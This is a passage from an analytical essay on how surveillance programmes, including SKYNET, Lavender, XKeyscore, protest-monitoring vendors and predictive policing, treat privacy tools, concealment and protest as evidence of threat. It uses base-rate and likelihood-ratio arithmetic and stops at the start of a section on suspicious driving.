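The analysts had only seven known courier phones with which to test the random forest. They hid each phone in turn, trained the forest to tell the other six from a random sample of Pakistani selectors, and checked how highly it scored the hidden one. The comparison used 100,000 random selectors, all of which they assumed to be harmless. With the threshold set so that the forest missed half the couriers, it wrongly flagged 0.18 percent of the random selectors.

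That sounds impressive until it is applied to the whole population:

55,000,000 × 0.0018 = 99,000 false flags

To get more training examples, the analysts searched intelligence reports for the word "courier" and kept the phone numbers in them that had "interesting" travel patterns. Adding these cut the false positive rate to 0.008 percent, or about 4,400 false flags, at the same miss rate. If there had been 100 couriers to find, the forest would have flagged 50 of them both before and after the change, but the share of flags that were right would have risen from about one in 2,000 to about one in 90.

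The lower rate is a big improvement, but neither figure is very reliable. With only seven couriers, detecting or missing one phone changes recall by 14 percentage points. The new examples were not confirmed couriers, and analysts had chosen them partly for their travel patterns, which the detector also measured. On another measure in the same slides, which gives more weight to couriers ranked near the very top of the list, the extra data made the results slightly worse.

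There is also no sign that the NSA drew up a list of 99,000 suspects. The analysts looked at the 500 people with the highest scores and found that the agency was already monitoring 21 of them, whereas a random 500 would have included fewer than one. They took this to mean that they were "on the right track". The result does show that the forest did better than chance at finding people the NSA already suspected, but those suspicions could be wrong. The other 479 could have been undiscovered couriers or people who travelled a lot.

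One of the top results was a journalist, Ahmad Zaidan, who was Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad and had interviewed Osama bin Laden several times. The analysts thought the highest-scoring selector among those that travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore was probably his. Their slide shows his photograph and describes him as a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood who "works for Al Jazeera". Zaidan "absolutely" denied belonging to either group. Peter Bergen, a journalist who had also interviewed bin Laden, pointed out that by this standard any reporter who spent time with al-Qaeda would be suspect.

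The software may have measured everything correctly. A reporter who covers al-Qaeda has to travel to the same places as its couriers and may take similar precautions. The claim that Zaidan was a member came from people. He already had a number on a US terrorism watch list, so The Intercept inferred that officials had suspected him before SKYNET gave him a score. The analysts then presented the score as an example of the program working. Anyone reading the slide could easily count the watch-list entry and the matching pattern as two separate pieces of evidence, when both might have resulted from his meeting militants for his job.

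No published document connects a SKYNET score to a drone strike, although many accounts say that the scores led to strikes. The Intercept did note that US forces often located drone targets partly through phone data, and it quoted Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, as saying in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata". The American Civil Liberties Union's *SKYNET* (2015), a page that introduces the second set of slides, lists "analytic triage" as the stage after the automated analysis, which suggests that people sorted the results before anything else happened.

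In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call that an Israeli military system called Lavender had scored Gaza's residents on how likely they were to belong to Hamas or Islamic Jihad. The officers said the system marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants early in the war. They said they often spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike, mostly to check that the target was male, although a sample had shown that the system was wrong about one time in ten. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

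The detail about phones comes from a book in which the commander of Israel's signals intelligence unit explained how to build such a machine. The book's examples of features that could raise a person's score include changing phones every few months, changing address often, and being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant. Abraham's report doesn't establish how much any of these counted in Lavender. It includes an officer's remark that Palestinians change phones all the time during a war, because they lose them or pass them to relatives. Changing phones often may have been informative in peacetime, when it was unusual, but during the war displaced families did it out of necessity.

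### Privacy tools as evidence

The cases so far concern behaviour that might be an attempt to hide, but other detectors and investigators have looked for privacy tools such as Tor and Tails. Tor is free software that passes internet traffic through several relays, which makes it hard for a website to tell who is visiting and for an eavesdropper to tell which sites a person visits. Tails is an operating system that runs from a USB stick, sends all internet traffic through Tor and leaves little trace on the computer.

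In July 2014 Jacob Appelbaum and colleagues, reporting for the German broadcasters NDR and WDR, published rules from XKeyscore, an NSA system for searching internet traffic. The rules picked out people who connected to the servers that Tor uses to list its relays. A student ran one of these servers in Nuremberg. Other rules marked visits to the Tor website from outside the United States and its four closest intelligence partners, and searches for Tails. A comment in the code described Tails as a tool "advocated by extremists on extremist forums".

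These were simple, fixed rules that matched a web address or a search term, and there is no reason to think they misfired. A reader who looked up Tails out of curiosity would have matched just as an extremist would. The word "extremists" came from a programmer's note to colleagues. It is less clear what happened to people afterwards, since a mark in XKeyscore made their traffic easier for an analyst to find but did not by itself start an investigation.

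French investigators drew the same inference without any prompting from software. On 8 December 2020 police arrested nine people whom the domestic intelligence service, the DGSI, considered part of the far left. One, known as Libre Flot, had fought alongside Kurdish forces against Islamic State in Syria. Seven faced charges of associating to commit terrorism. *Criminalization of encryption*, by the French digital rights group La Quadrature du Net, quotes at length from the case file. The group campaigns for encryption and one of its members later testified at the trial, so its commentary is partisan, but the quotations show how the investigators reasoned.

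In its note requesting an investigation, the DGSI wrote that everyone in the group had adopted "a clandestine behavior", and listed encrypted apps, Tails, Tor and public wifi as evidence. Prosecutors and judges copied that sentence, and La Quadrature du Net found it more than a hundred times in the file. The DGSI also used the group's wariness of phones to justify its most intrusive surveillance, including hidden microphones in private places. After the arrests, investigators and the judge in charge asked more than 150 questions about encryption and digital habits, including whether the suspect was "anti-GAFA" (opposed to Google, Apple, Facebook and Amazon). Prosecutors also recorded that a defendant had persuaded his mother to use Signal, an ordinary encrypted messaging app.

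During a Covid lockdown, one of the defendants had taught others how to use Tails. The investigating judge treated this workshop as one of the "material facts" that showed participation in a terrorist group, both for the person who gave it and for those who attended. The judge also blamed encryption for the shortage of incriminating messages. That argument is hard to answer because it treats an absence of evidence as evidence. It was also factually weak, since the DGSI had accessed all or part of six of the seven defendants' phones.

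Some of the defendants' conduct falls outside lawful non-cooperation. Several refused to give the police the codes to their devices, which can be a crime in France. One of them, Loïc, told the court he had expected the DGSI to get into his devices anyway and find that he was not dangerous. Withholding the code was therefore "my way of showing my refusal". Using Signal or Tor was legal, as the presiding judge acknowledged before asking why anyone would want to conceal information.

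On 22 December 2023 the Paris criminal court convicted all seven defendants. Their prison sentences ranged from two years, fully suspended, to five years, partly suspended. Nobody went back to prison, because of the time some had already spent in detention. *Encryption discussion during the 8 December trial* (2024), which La Quadrature du Net wrote for EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, reports that the court treated the use of privacy tools as a sign of wanting to hide and of terrorist intent.

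Besides the material on encryption, the court heard about explosives, weapons and what prosecutors called paramilitary training, and it mentioned the defendants' private remarks about the state and political violence in its reasoning. Supporters say that the explosives were firecrackers and that most of the weapons were legal. The Nation (2023) reported from the trial that the defendants had no identifiable plan for violence against state institutions. These accounts don't show whether the court would have convicted the defendants without the material on encryption. According to EDRi's account, encryption got much less attention in the hearings than in the prosecution's documents.

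Six of the seven appealed. The supporters' book *Qui terrorise qui* (tahin party, 2026), which went to press in March, gives the dates of the new trial as 4 to 22 May 2026. It also says that in December 2025 the European Court of Human Rights asked the French government to clarify legal points about the secret intelligence report that had opened the case.

### How much does hiding prove?

Security services would lose useful information if they ignored concealment entirely, because attackers do hide and have more reason to than most people. Bin Laden avoided phones and relied on couriers, and in a 2010 letter he worried that someone might plant a tracking chip on a journalist who came to meet him. The CIA eventually found his house partly by studying the calling patterns of one of those couriers.

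How much information it contains depends on a ratio:

likelihood ratio = P(hides | attacker) / P(hides | harmless)

The likelihood ratio is the share of attackers who use a certain tool or precaution divided by the share of harmless people who do. Multiplying the initial odds that someone is an attacker by this ratio gives the odds after they are seen using that tool or precaution. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio below 1 makes it less likely that the person is an attacker.

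Suppose, as an invented example, that one person in 10,000 is an attacker and that 90 percent of attackers use encrypted messaging. As more of the public adopts encrypted messaging, attackers make up a smaller share of its users.

| Harmless people who use it | Likelihood ratio | Chance that a user is an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 1 in 112 |
| 10% | 9 | 1 in 1,112 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 1 in 5,556 |
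| 90% | 1 | 1 in 10,000 |

The attackers behave identically in every row, so the ratio changes only because the behaviour of harmless people does. The ratio is also limited because its numerator, the share of attackers who use the tool, cannot exceed 1. Once half of all harmless people use a tool, its ratio cannot be higher than 2, even if every attacker uses it.

Encrypted messaging has moved far down this table as its use has spread. WhatsApp, one of the apps French investigators asked about and one of the 51 tools in Xinjiang, said in 2020 that it had more than two billion users. That year the European Commission advised its staff to use Signal. Tor and Tails are much less common, so their ratios may well be higher. An investigator could also fairly reply that the French defendants used several tools together, a collection that one judge at the trial called a "complete arsenal".

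But adding up tools in this way can greatly exaggerate the evidence. Suppose that 60 percent of attackers and 6 percent of harmless people use each of three tools, which gives each tool a ratio of 10. Treating the tools as independent clues means multiplying the three ratios to get 1,000. If the people who use one of the tools always use the other two, the true ratio for all three is still 10. People do tend to adopt privacy tools together, since someone who goes to a workshop on Tails is likely to leave with Tor as well, and perhaps Signal.

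The ratio also depends on which harmless people investigators use for comparison. The French defendants told the court that such tools were ordinary among activists, who expect the state to watch them. If 80 percent of the peaceful members of an activist circle use Signal, the ratio within that circle is at most 1.25, however rare the app is among the public. Investigators who already know that a suspect is an activist should use the activists' figure, because using the public's would count the suspect's politics a second time, as evidence of concealment.

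The state can also raise the ratio. Nurmuhemmet, who had lived in Xinjiang, said that people there were frightened because they did not know which apps or files the authorities considered unlawful. If fear drives most harmless users away from a tool, there is more reason to suspect those who keep using it. The ratio in the example would rise from 1.8 to 18 if the share of harmless people using the tool fell from 50 percent to 5 percent, even with no more attackers. The harmless people who still used it would mostly be stubborn, principled or badly informed.

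A competent attacker who learns that the police look for phones that go dark can leave a phone switched on at home or give it to a friend to carry. As more of them do this, the share of attackers who go dark falls, and if it drops below the share of innocent people who do, going dark becomes slight evidence of innocence. Agencies rarely publish either share. The NSA's analysts estimated how often their whole detector flagged presumably harmless phones, but that detector combined 80 features, and only seven couriers represented the hostile group.

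Some forms of concealment probably keep a high ratio. Changing SIM cards every day is expensive and inconvenient, and in a peaceful country few people would do it without a strong reason. That reason might still be to hide from an abusive partner or protect a confidential source.

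## How have boycotts, strikes and protests become threat reports?

People who organise a protest or a strike usually want attention, so they post the time and place and ask strangers to come. Software can easily find these posts. Companies and police forces then pass them along, and in doing so can present an announcement as a warning.

### One alert in Los Angeles

In May 2022 the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, which campaigns against surveillance by the Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD), held its weekly meeting in a community space. The meeting consisted of a panel on how police monitor social media, followed by tacos. A company called NC4 had sent the LAPD an alert that described the event as a "Planned Protest" and warned of disruptions. According to the Brennan Center (2022), a law and policy institute that had a speaker on the panel, one of the venue's founders obtained the alert by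 requesting police emails that mentioned the address.

| Stage | What happened | What could have filtered it out |
|---|---|---|
| Match | NC4 picked up the meeting, apparently from social media | Ignoring indoor meetings with no sign of trouble |
| Vendor's alert | NC4 labelled it a "Planned Protest" and warned of disruptions | Requiring a stated reason for any such warning |
| Police bulletin | LAPD communications staff listed the meeting in an update for several divisions, possibly because of the alert | Leaving out events that need no officers |
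| Police response | None that the speaker reported | |

It is unclear whether software or a person selected the meeting, though the speaker assumed an analyst had written the alert. The police update also listed sporting events and a Tupac Shakur exhibition, so being listed did not imply wrongdoing. NC4's caption was worse because it gave officers a reason to expect trouble at a talk and left out the details that would have shown the mistake. The LAPD still had the email about three months later.

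### Organisers as "threat actors"

Freddie Gray, a 25-year-old black man, died in April 2015 after being injured in a Baltimore police van. Many days of peaceful protest and some rioting followed. ZeroFOX, a local cybersecurity company, monitored 62 "threat actors" and 187 "threat influencers", according to The Independent's *#BlackLivesMatter activists were 'monitored by cyber security firm'*. They included DeRay McKesson and Johnetta Elzie, organisers in the Black Lives Matter movement against police violence.

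ZeroFOX rated two Black Lives Matter organisers a "high severity" physical threat and recommended continuous monitoring, but offered no evidence that anyone suspected them of a crime, according to The Intercept's *FBI Hired Social Media Surveillance Firm That Labeled Black Lives Matter Organizers* (2023). The company cited their coordination of the protests and their "massive followings". *During B'more Uprising, City Officials Criminalized Hashtags* (2015), published by the black community organisation IBW21, reports that ZeroFOX listed another user as a physical threat just for "coordinating supplies for protesters".

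Some of the threats that week were real. Hackers knocked out the city's website, and ZeroFOX advised the city to strengthen its defences. Technical.ly noted at the time that ZeroFOX staff also found accounts impersonating the police and the governor. But the company rated hackers, organisers and a person collecting supplies on the same scale. A large following is a reasonable proxy for how many people might turn up but a poor one for whether they will hurt anybody, and ZeroFOX's ratings did not separate the two.

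The published accounts do not show how much of the rating was automated. They also do not show that the city paid for it. ZeroFOX's chief executive emailed the mayor's office during the unrest to offer data showing that Baltimore was "trending to be much worse" than New York, which reads at least partly like a sales pitch. Someone in the city government also compiled a spreadsheet of 71 "threatening" posts from a single day. One entry, under the heading "rebellion", was for a woman in Chicago who had shared a post about medical help for protesters.

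In 2016 the FBI visited Elzie's parents to tell them she must not attend the Republican convention in Cleveland. Elzie told The Intercept she had never planned to go, and that impostors on Twitter had used her name to say she would be there to stir up violence. Nothing published connects the visit to ZeroFOX's report. The FBI hired the company in 2021, and in 2023 ZeroFOX said it had since improved its labelling and that human analysts now checked every alert.

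### Alerts on campus

Two former university police chiefs launched Social Sentinel in 2015 to find online threats of suicide and shootings. The company told colleges that its software compared more than a billion posts a day with a "language of harm". The Dallas Morning News' *The Black Box* (2022) analysed more than 4,200 posts that the service had flagged to four colleges and found no imminent, serious threat in any of them. One post quoted a pop song about shooting stars, and another advertised a spear-fishing gun as a prize.

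In 2019 an administrator at North Carolina A&T, a historically black university, asked colleagues to cancel the service, estimating that 90 percent of its alerts were false positives. The administrator seems to have counted any post worth knowing about as a correct alert, whereas the reporters looked for imminent danger. Imminent danger is so rare that the implied precision of 10 percent would be high for a service detecting only that.

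The reporters' sample implies a much lower precision for serious threats. If more than about one alert in 1,400 were serious, the chance of finding none in 4,200 would be below 5 percent. So if those four colleges were typical, serious threats probably made up less than 0.1 percent of alerts. The police chief at the University of North Texas, who defended the service, estimated that 99.9 percent of its alerts needed no action. The company's chief executive said it errs on the side of caution and that the service had helped stop students from harming themselves, but gave no examples from a college.

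Most of these alerts came from software misreading words, but *Tracked* (2022), from the same newspaper, shows that some colleges also deliberately used the service to monitor protests. Before a US senator's town hall in 2017, supervisors told a police analyst at Kennesaw State University in Georgia to enter information about demonstrators and protest groups into Social Sentinel, and the analyst did so. At the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, a company employee entered keywords to find posts about protests over a Confederate statue.

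The chief executive insisted that "the word protest is not even in our engines". That may be true of the built-in language of harm, but customers could add their own search terms, so leaving the word out did not protect protesters. A company white paper promoted the service as a way to learn about "leaders or agitators" in a crowd.

Yet in November 2015 a company employee had sent the University of North Texas a suitable safeguard, a draft rule against monitoring protests unless they threatened public safety. It is unclear whether the university adopted it, and none of the colleges that answered the reporters had rules specific to the service.

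### Gaza protests in Los Angeles

Dataminr, which has had full access to X's public posts since the site was called Twitter, sends real-time alerts to newsrooms, companies and police forces. According to LAPD emails that The Intercept obtained, the company told the department about more than 50 protests between October 2023 and April 2024, at least a dozen of them in advance. Many were against Israel's war in Gaza. The alerts arrived in feeds with names such as "LA demonstrations" and "LA unrest".

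Two days before a peaceful protest outside the Israeli consulate, a Dataminr account manager sent one of the advance warnings by emailing three officers a link to a professor's tweet about it, apparently because the software had missed the tweet. Accounts differ on how much of the rest was automated. Dataminr said in 2020 that AI alone generated 97 percent of its alerts, but insiders told The Intercept that people searching for keywords did most of the work (*Twitter Surveillance Startup Targets Communities of Color for Police*, 2020). The company would not give a separate figure for police alerts, so both accounts could be true.

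Dataminr's software mistakenly forwarded angry tweets from Taylor Swift fans to the LAPD under the heading "L.A. Threats and Disruptions", although the fans were only complaining about Ticketmaster. The protest alerts were a different problem, since most of them seem to have been accurate reports of protests, sent to a customer whose feeds were set up to receive them.

Dataminr could easily have filtered out some of these alerts. During the protests over the police killing of George Floyd in 2020, it sent Minneapolis police a tweet that read, in full, "Peaceful protest at Lake & Lyndale." When The Intercept asked about one such alert for *Police Surveilled George Floyd Protests With Help From Twitter-Affiliated Startup Dataminr* (2020), Dataminr replied that it was about a blocked intersection. Police need to know about blocked roads, but an alert could give the location without the protester's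 post and photograph. Twitter's rules barred developers from monitoring protests, though Twitter maintained that Dataminr's police product complied with them.

It is also unclear whether the LAPD acted on any of the alerts.

### The Philadelphia bulletin

People can also turn protest into threat reports without an automated detector. The Delaware Valley Intelligence Center in Philadelphia is a fusion centre, one of many US offices where federal, state and local police share intelligence. In a bulletin dated 4 December 2025, its staff warned other agencies that "domestic violent extremists" were "likely interested in targeting" AI data centres. Sledge and Biddle (2026) made the bulletin public in *Philly Cops Admit That They're Tracking "First Amendment Activity" Critical of AI*. They describe staff combing through online comments, and no account of the bulletin mentions an automated step.

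The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that users of a local anti-capitalist blog and other sites had talked about burning down data centres or visiting them with explosives. Police could reasonably want to know whether any of them meant it. But the bulletin also cited a Facebook meme and references to a fictional anti-robot movement in the novel *Dune*, and it listed "disruptive First Amendment activity" as an indicator of risk. Its writers admitted to "a lack of specific information on plans" to attack data centres in the area, and gave their assessment "medium confidence".

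The writers drew on news articles, a journal article and federal reports based on public information. The published accounts don't suggest that they checked whether attackers join disruptive protests more often than other opponents of data centres. Opposition to data centres is common in the towns around Philadelphia, so officers who follow the indicator will mostly find residents. An editor could have kept the threats of arson and cut the meme, the novel and the indicator.

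A police spokesman said that such assessments provide "situational awareness" and do not characterise protected speech as criminal. That may well be the intention, but other agencies can use a label in ways its writers did not foresee. Between December 2022 and May 2023, Georgia authorities obtained at least 17 arrest warrants with affidavits claiming that the Department of Homeland Security had classified a group opposed to a police training centre as "Domestic Violent Extremists". The department had never done so, according to the NAACP Legal Defense Fund (2023), a civil rights law organisation. The warrants covered protesters, a legal observer and three people who ran a bail fund.

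There have been other reports like the Philadelphia bulletin. Wired's *US Law Enforcement Warns of 'Anti-Tech Extremism' as AI Hatred Grows* (2026) draws on more than 1,000 pages of unpublished reports from federal agencies and fusion centres. These reports are part of a shift that followed NSPM-7, a presidential memorandum on political violence.

### Unions and strikes

Employers have a commercial reason to look for organisers, so a flag on a union supporter is less likely to be an accident. *New Amazon Worker Chat App Would Ban Words Like "Union"* (Klippenstein, 2022) reports on documents describing Amazon's 2022 plan for an internal messaging app that would automatically block and flag posts containing terms related to unions, as well as "slave labor" and "restrooms". Such a simple word monitor could not distinguish a call to strike from a question about restrooms. Amazon said it would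 filter only offensive or harassing language, according to *Amazon wanted to ban workers from saying 'union,' 'living wage,' and 'freedom'* (Bateman, 2022). The app was still a proposal, so the documents do not show that any worker's post was blocked.

The evidence of monitoring by people is firmer. In September 2020 Amazon deleted two job listings for analysts who would track "labor organizing threats against the company", according to Fortune (2020). The analysts' team also handled insider threats and the theft of trade secrets. Input describes leaked reports in which Amazon's security staff recorded the date, time, place and number of participants at labour actions. Amazon confirmed that it had hired operatives from the detective agency Pinkerton to gather intelligence on warehouse workers, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Secret Amazon Reports Expose the Company's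 Surveillance of Labor and Environmental Groups* (2020). The company defended its monitoring as ordinary security for its employees and buildings.

Whole Foods, which Amazon owns, reportedly used heat maps to score the risk of unionisation. The inputs included racial diversity, employee loyalty, calls to a tip line and safety violations. Because safety violations counted towards the score, the company could lower it by making the workplace safer.

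### Software that forecasts unrest

Researchers have tried to predict protests and strikes. *Future Protest Made Risky* (Grill, 2021) reviewed 53 papers on the subject from 2010 to 2019. Most of the systems relied on Twitter, but some added restaurant cancellations, satellite weather data or statistics on the use of Tor. Their methods ranged from counting hashtags to deep learning. One system searched Tumblr for relevant posts and extracted the dates they announced.

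These papers seldom distinguish lawful events from dangerous ones. *Pricing a Protest* (Goode, Krishnan and colleagues, 2015), for instance, groups protests, strikes and "occupy" movements as "disruptive events". As Grill points out, most systems predict unrest of every kind and leave officials to decide which events call for intervention. The software therefore lacks a filter that could protect a lawful strike, and each customer has to supply one.

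Another problem is that this kind of forecasting works best on the people who are most open about their plans. The team behind EMBERS, a large forecasting project funded by a US intelligence research agency, noted that labour and student unions often circulate announcements, which improves predictions. Protests that nobody discusses online beforehand are much harder to forecast, and the same is presumably true of secret attacks.

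Researchers argue that protest forecasts could help travellers avoid trouble and governments respond to grievances early. Grill doubts the second benefit, because the authorities have usually already heard the protesters' grievances and rejected them. Grill wants this research, and governments' use of it, to stop, but accepts that it might help to expose human rights abuses. The EMBERS team answers that the remedy for abuse is "transparent and accountable democratic systems, not outlawing science".

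The products obviously serve one side, which makes it harder to believe they will be used accountably. The Austrian company Prewave sells predictive alerts about strikes and other disruptions to supply chains, and has advertised its technology as "shitstorm insurance". A leaked draft of the EU's AI law classed the prediction of social unrest as high-risk, which would have brought strict transparency rules, but the official 2021 proposal dropped that classification.

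### Where are the boycotts?

There is much less evidence on boycotts than on protests. None of the alerts described so far concerned a consumer boycott. The closest is an entry in the LAPD's event updates for a meeting about a campaign to make the University of California divest, or sell certain investments. The Taylor Swift fans were dissatisfied customers, but they were complaining about a company, not refusing to buy from it.

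This may be because a boycott has no crowd for the police to manage. Companies have more reason than the police to worry about boycotts, and a service like Prewave's could plausibly detect calls for one, but companies rarely have to release their alerts the way US police departments do. Many similar posts calling for a boycott might also trip a platform's spam or coordination filter, though this is only an inference.

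### What police need to know about a crowd

Some protests turn violent, so officers who ignored every post about a planned protest would miss some real warnings. *Quantifying social media predictors of violence during the 6 January US Capitol insurrection* gives the examples of Charlottesville, where a peaceful protester died, and Kenosha, where two people died. Before the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, the FBI switched from Dataminr, whose keyword alerts one FBI official had called "crucial", to ZeroFOX. A report by Senate Democrats found that the change had hampered the FBI's efforts to detect threats.

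Crowd size matters even when nobody expects violence, because police may need to close roads, keep rival groups apart or make sure ambulances can get through. Stanford CIS quotes Richard Forno, a cybersecurity professor, on the criticism of ZeroFOX's report. He thought police "can and should" use the tools available to keep routes open and check for violence.

A company can tell its staff about protests without calling the organisers a threat. In the same week that ZeroFOX rated McKesson and Elzie, the energy company Exelon sent its staff a list of upcoming protests in Baltimore, with times and places. For one protest, the list also included the number of people who had signed up on Facebook, 1,600, and the distance to the company's buildings. IBW21 objects to this monitoring too, and the monitoring could still discourage people from protesting. But employees could use Exelon's list to plan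 their journey home without being told that the protesters were dangerous.

Police could keep event plans separate from threat reports. An event plan needs a place, a time, a likely turnout and perhaps an organiser's phone number, and police can delete most of it when the event is over. A threat report needs evidence that a particular person or group intends violence, such as a credible post about bringing explosives. Under this system, the Baltimore user who was coordinating supplies might have appeared in an event plan as a useful contact.

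## Does predictive policing treat refusal as danger?

Predictive policing uses past records to forecast where crimes will happen or who will be involved in them. In the American programmes that outsiders have been able to study, the software seldom counts refusal as a sign of danger. The documented harms mostly concern race, poverty and earlier contact with the police. Refusal usually matters later, when someone singled out by a forecast declines to cooperate with officers who visit or stop them.

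### Forecasting places and scoring people

Software that forecasts places learns from a log of incidents, each with a time, a location and a type of crime. PredPol, once the best-known American product, assumed that one crime makes others nearby more likely, much as an earthquake sets off aftershocks. It estimated the crime rate in a district at time t as:

rate(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μ is a constant background rate, θ is how strongly one incident leads to others, and ω is how quickly that effect fades. The sum runs over past incidents, each at a time tᵢ. The formula contains nothing about individuals, so refusing to talk to an officer cannot affect it unless someone logs the refusal as an incident.

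Software that scores people learns from records attached to names, such as arrests, injuries and known associates. A refusal can affect such a score because it may leave a record under the person's name. The EU now bans some predictions of this kind. Systems that screen travellers rely more on routes and bookings.

### How a forecast feeds itself

Police discover crimes only in the places they go, and those discoveries shape the next forecast. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this with balls in an urn.

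In a simple urn model, two districts, North and South, have equal crime and share one officer. Each morning the officer draws a ball from an urn of red and black balls, goes North if it is red or South if it is black, and puts it back. If the officer finds a crime that day, they add another ball of the same colour. The balls represent crime records, and the share of red balls is the forecast for North.

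Suppose the urn starts with one ball of each colour. The officer happens to go North on the first day and finds a crime, so two of the three balls are red and the chance of going North again is 67 percent. A second find there raises it to 75 percent. South has just as much crime, but nobody is there to record it. Lucky finds in South can still reverse the trend, but each new ball changes the forecast less than the one before, and eventually it settles.

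The forecast settles at a random split, and the odds depend only on how many balls of each colour there were at the start. With one of each, every final split is equally likely, so there is an even chance that one district ends up with more than three quarters of the patrols. With 60 red and 40 black, the forecast will probably stay fairly close to 60 percent. The loop then preserves an old imbalance, which may only reflect where the police used to patrol.

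Small real differences in crime between districts make the result worse. If police find a crime on 10 percent of visits to one district and 11 percent of visits to the other, the model eventually sends every patrol to the second. Ensign and colleagues also ran the model with estimates of drug use in Oakland, California. Of the two districts with the most recorded incidents, the busier one should have received 56.7 percent of the patrols, but the model gave it all of them.

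Because crimes that residents report enter the log regardless of where the officer is, they weakened the feedback loop, but they did not remove it. Ensign and colleagues propose discarding some of the crimes that police discover, and a larger share where police go more often. If officers spend 90 percent of their time in North, the software keeps 10 percent of the discoveries from there and 90 percent of those from South. The two districts then count equally, because 0.9 × 0.1 equals 0.1 × 0.9. In simulations of PredPol, this filter kept the forecasts near the correct split, although they were still noisy. It might not work in a real city, where the share of crimes that police hear about varies between districts.

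Kristian Lum and William Isaac had earlier simulated PredPol with Oakland's police records, and it picked out mostly black neighbourhoods as drug crime hotspots, according to the *Oxford Handbook on AI Ethics Book Chapter on Race and Gender* (2019). In a Los Angeles field trial, however, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler found no significant difference in the racial make-up of arrests between days when officers followed the software and days when they followed human analysts (*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, 2018). Two of those three researchers had helped to found PredPol, and the trial could not rule out a bias that the software and the analysts shared.

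Arrests at protests could produce the same loop. If police arrest people every month for blocking the road outside a courthouse and log each arrest as an incident, a forecast based on those records would send more patrols to that street. Neither the simulations nor the Los Angeles trial tested this.

### What an arrest record measures

Scores for people have a similar weakness. No database records how dangerous somebody is, so designers use contact with the police as the label. For someone who really has committed an offence, that label depends on more than the offence:

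P(arrest) = P(offence) × P(police notice) × P(police then make an arrest)

If two people commit the same minor offences but police notice one person's three times as often, that person will have roughly three times as many arrests. Software trained on arrests would rate that person as the greater risk.

A person who won't answer questions may attract more police attention, or may irritate an officer into making an arrest for obstruction instead of giving a warning. Prosecutors often drop charges after mass arrests at protests, but a score that counts arrests regardless of outcome will still include those arrests. Someone who complains repeatedly about a neighbour or an officer may appear in several police reports, and a crude score might count the reports without checking the person's role in them. These effects are plausible, but nobody has measured how much any of them adds to a real score.

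### Chicago's list

In 2013 Chicago police began piloting the Strategic Subject List, which ranked people by their risk of involvement in gun violence, as victims or shooters. The first version relied heavily on records of who had been arrested together to find people linked to homicide victims.

Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016) evaluated the pilot for the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, in *Predictions Put into Practice*. Of the 405 people who died by homicide in Chicago over the next year, three were among the 426 names on the list. As a detector of future victims, the list therefore had a recall and a precision of 0.7 percent each. The software had still found some people in real danger, since those on the list were roughly 47 times as likely to be killed as the average resident, whose risk was about 1.5 in 10,000.

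People on the list were about as likely to be shot or killed as similar people who were not on it, but police were more likely to arrest them for a shooting. The RAND team thought officers might have used the list to find leads in unsolved cases. If so, the list contributed to arrests that would then be used to calculate later scores.

Later versions scored nearly 400,000 people. In 2020, after the police had abandoned the programme, the city's inspector general criticised it for counting arrests that had not led to convictions. Neither evaluation reported separate results for people arrested at protests.

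### Refusing at the door in Pasco County

The clearest evidence about refusal comes from Pasco County, Florida, where the sheriff's office scored residents to find "prolific offenders". The Tampa Bay Times reported in 2020 that people gained points for merely being a suspect, and for arrests even if prosecutors dropped the charges. Techdirt's *Florida Sheriff’s Office Agrees To End ‘Predictive Policing’ Program That Targeted Students* reports that the office also rated schoolchildren, and that a single D grade in a semester or being the victim of a "personal crime" could count towards labelling a pupil "at risk".

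Deputies then went unannounced to the homes of people on the offender list and demanded to come in. If the residents or their parents did not cooperate, deputies ticketed them for missing house numbers or long grass, according to the Institute for Justice (2021), a libertarian-leaning law firm that sued the county on behalf of four residents. One of the four, Darlene Deegan, had a son on the list. Deputies came to her house repeatedly over three years, and she received $3,000 in fines, "allegedly in retaliation for her refusal to cooperate", according to Reason's *Pasco County sheriff will end predictive policing program to settle lawsuit* (2024).

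The software selected which households to visit, but deputies decided to punish people for refusing. If Deegan's allegation is right, a more accurate score would not have protected her, because the score was about her son and she was fined for how she answered the door. The punishment seems to have been deliberate and not limited to one officer. According to the Institute for Justice (2025), one deputy wrote in an email that the goal was to "get them to move away or go to prison". Another boasted in a performance review of giving a mother so many citations that she lost her home.

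The sheriff settled in December 2024, just before the trial. He admitted that the programme had led to repeated constitutional violations and promised never to resume it, according to the law firm's announcement, *Case Closed* (Wilson, 2024). The sheriff's office paid $105,000. It also said that it would "never apologize for keeping our community safe" and that a court had found its written policies constitutional, according to Fox 13's *Pasco Sheriff’s Office settles lawsuit over controversial data-driven policing program*. Both sides may have a point, since the complaint was largely about what deputies did at people's homes, which could be unconstitutional even if the written policies were lawful.

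### Quiet Skies

Under its Quiet Skies program, the US Transportation Security Administration used rules based on travel records and intelligence to pick out passengers who were not on the terrorist watch list. Air marshals then watched them on their flights. In 2018 the Boston Globe reported that marshals had followed about 5,000 Americans in a few months and that officials had found none who needed further scrutiny.

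Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem ended the programme in June 2025, saying it cost $200 million a year and had never stopped a terrorist, according to The Washington Times (2025). The lack of a caught terrorist is weak evidence by itself that the programme didn't work, because attackers on planes are so rare that even a good detector could operate for years without one to detect. But a government inspector had found in 2020 that the TSA lacked measures to show whether the programme worked, which is hard to excuse at that price.

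Politicians dispute whether Quiet Skies targeted dissent. Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, accused it of "targeting political opponents" in a statement published by Senator Paul's office. Gabbard had a personal interest, since she had complained in 2024 that marshals were following her. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, replied that Kristi Noem was "lying" about the programme's politicisation, in the committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Thompson Statement on Kristi Noem Continuing to Play Politics* (2025). Neither statement gives the number of political opponents the rules flagged. Even proof that the rules had flagged an opponent would not show whether a rule had misfired or an official had wanted that person watched.

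### Suspicious driving

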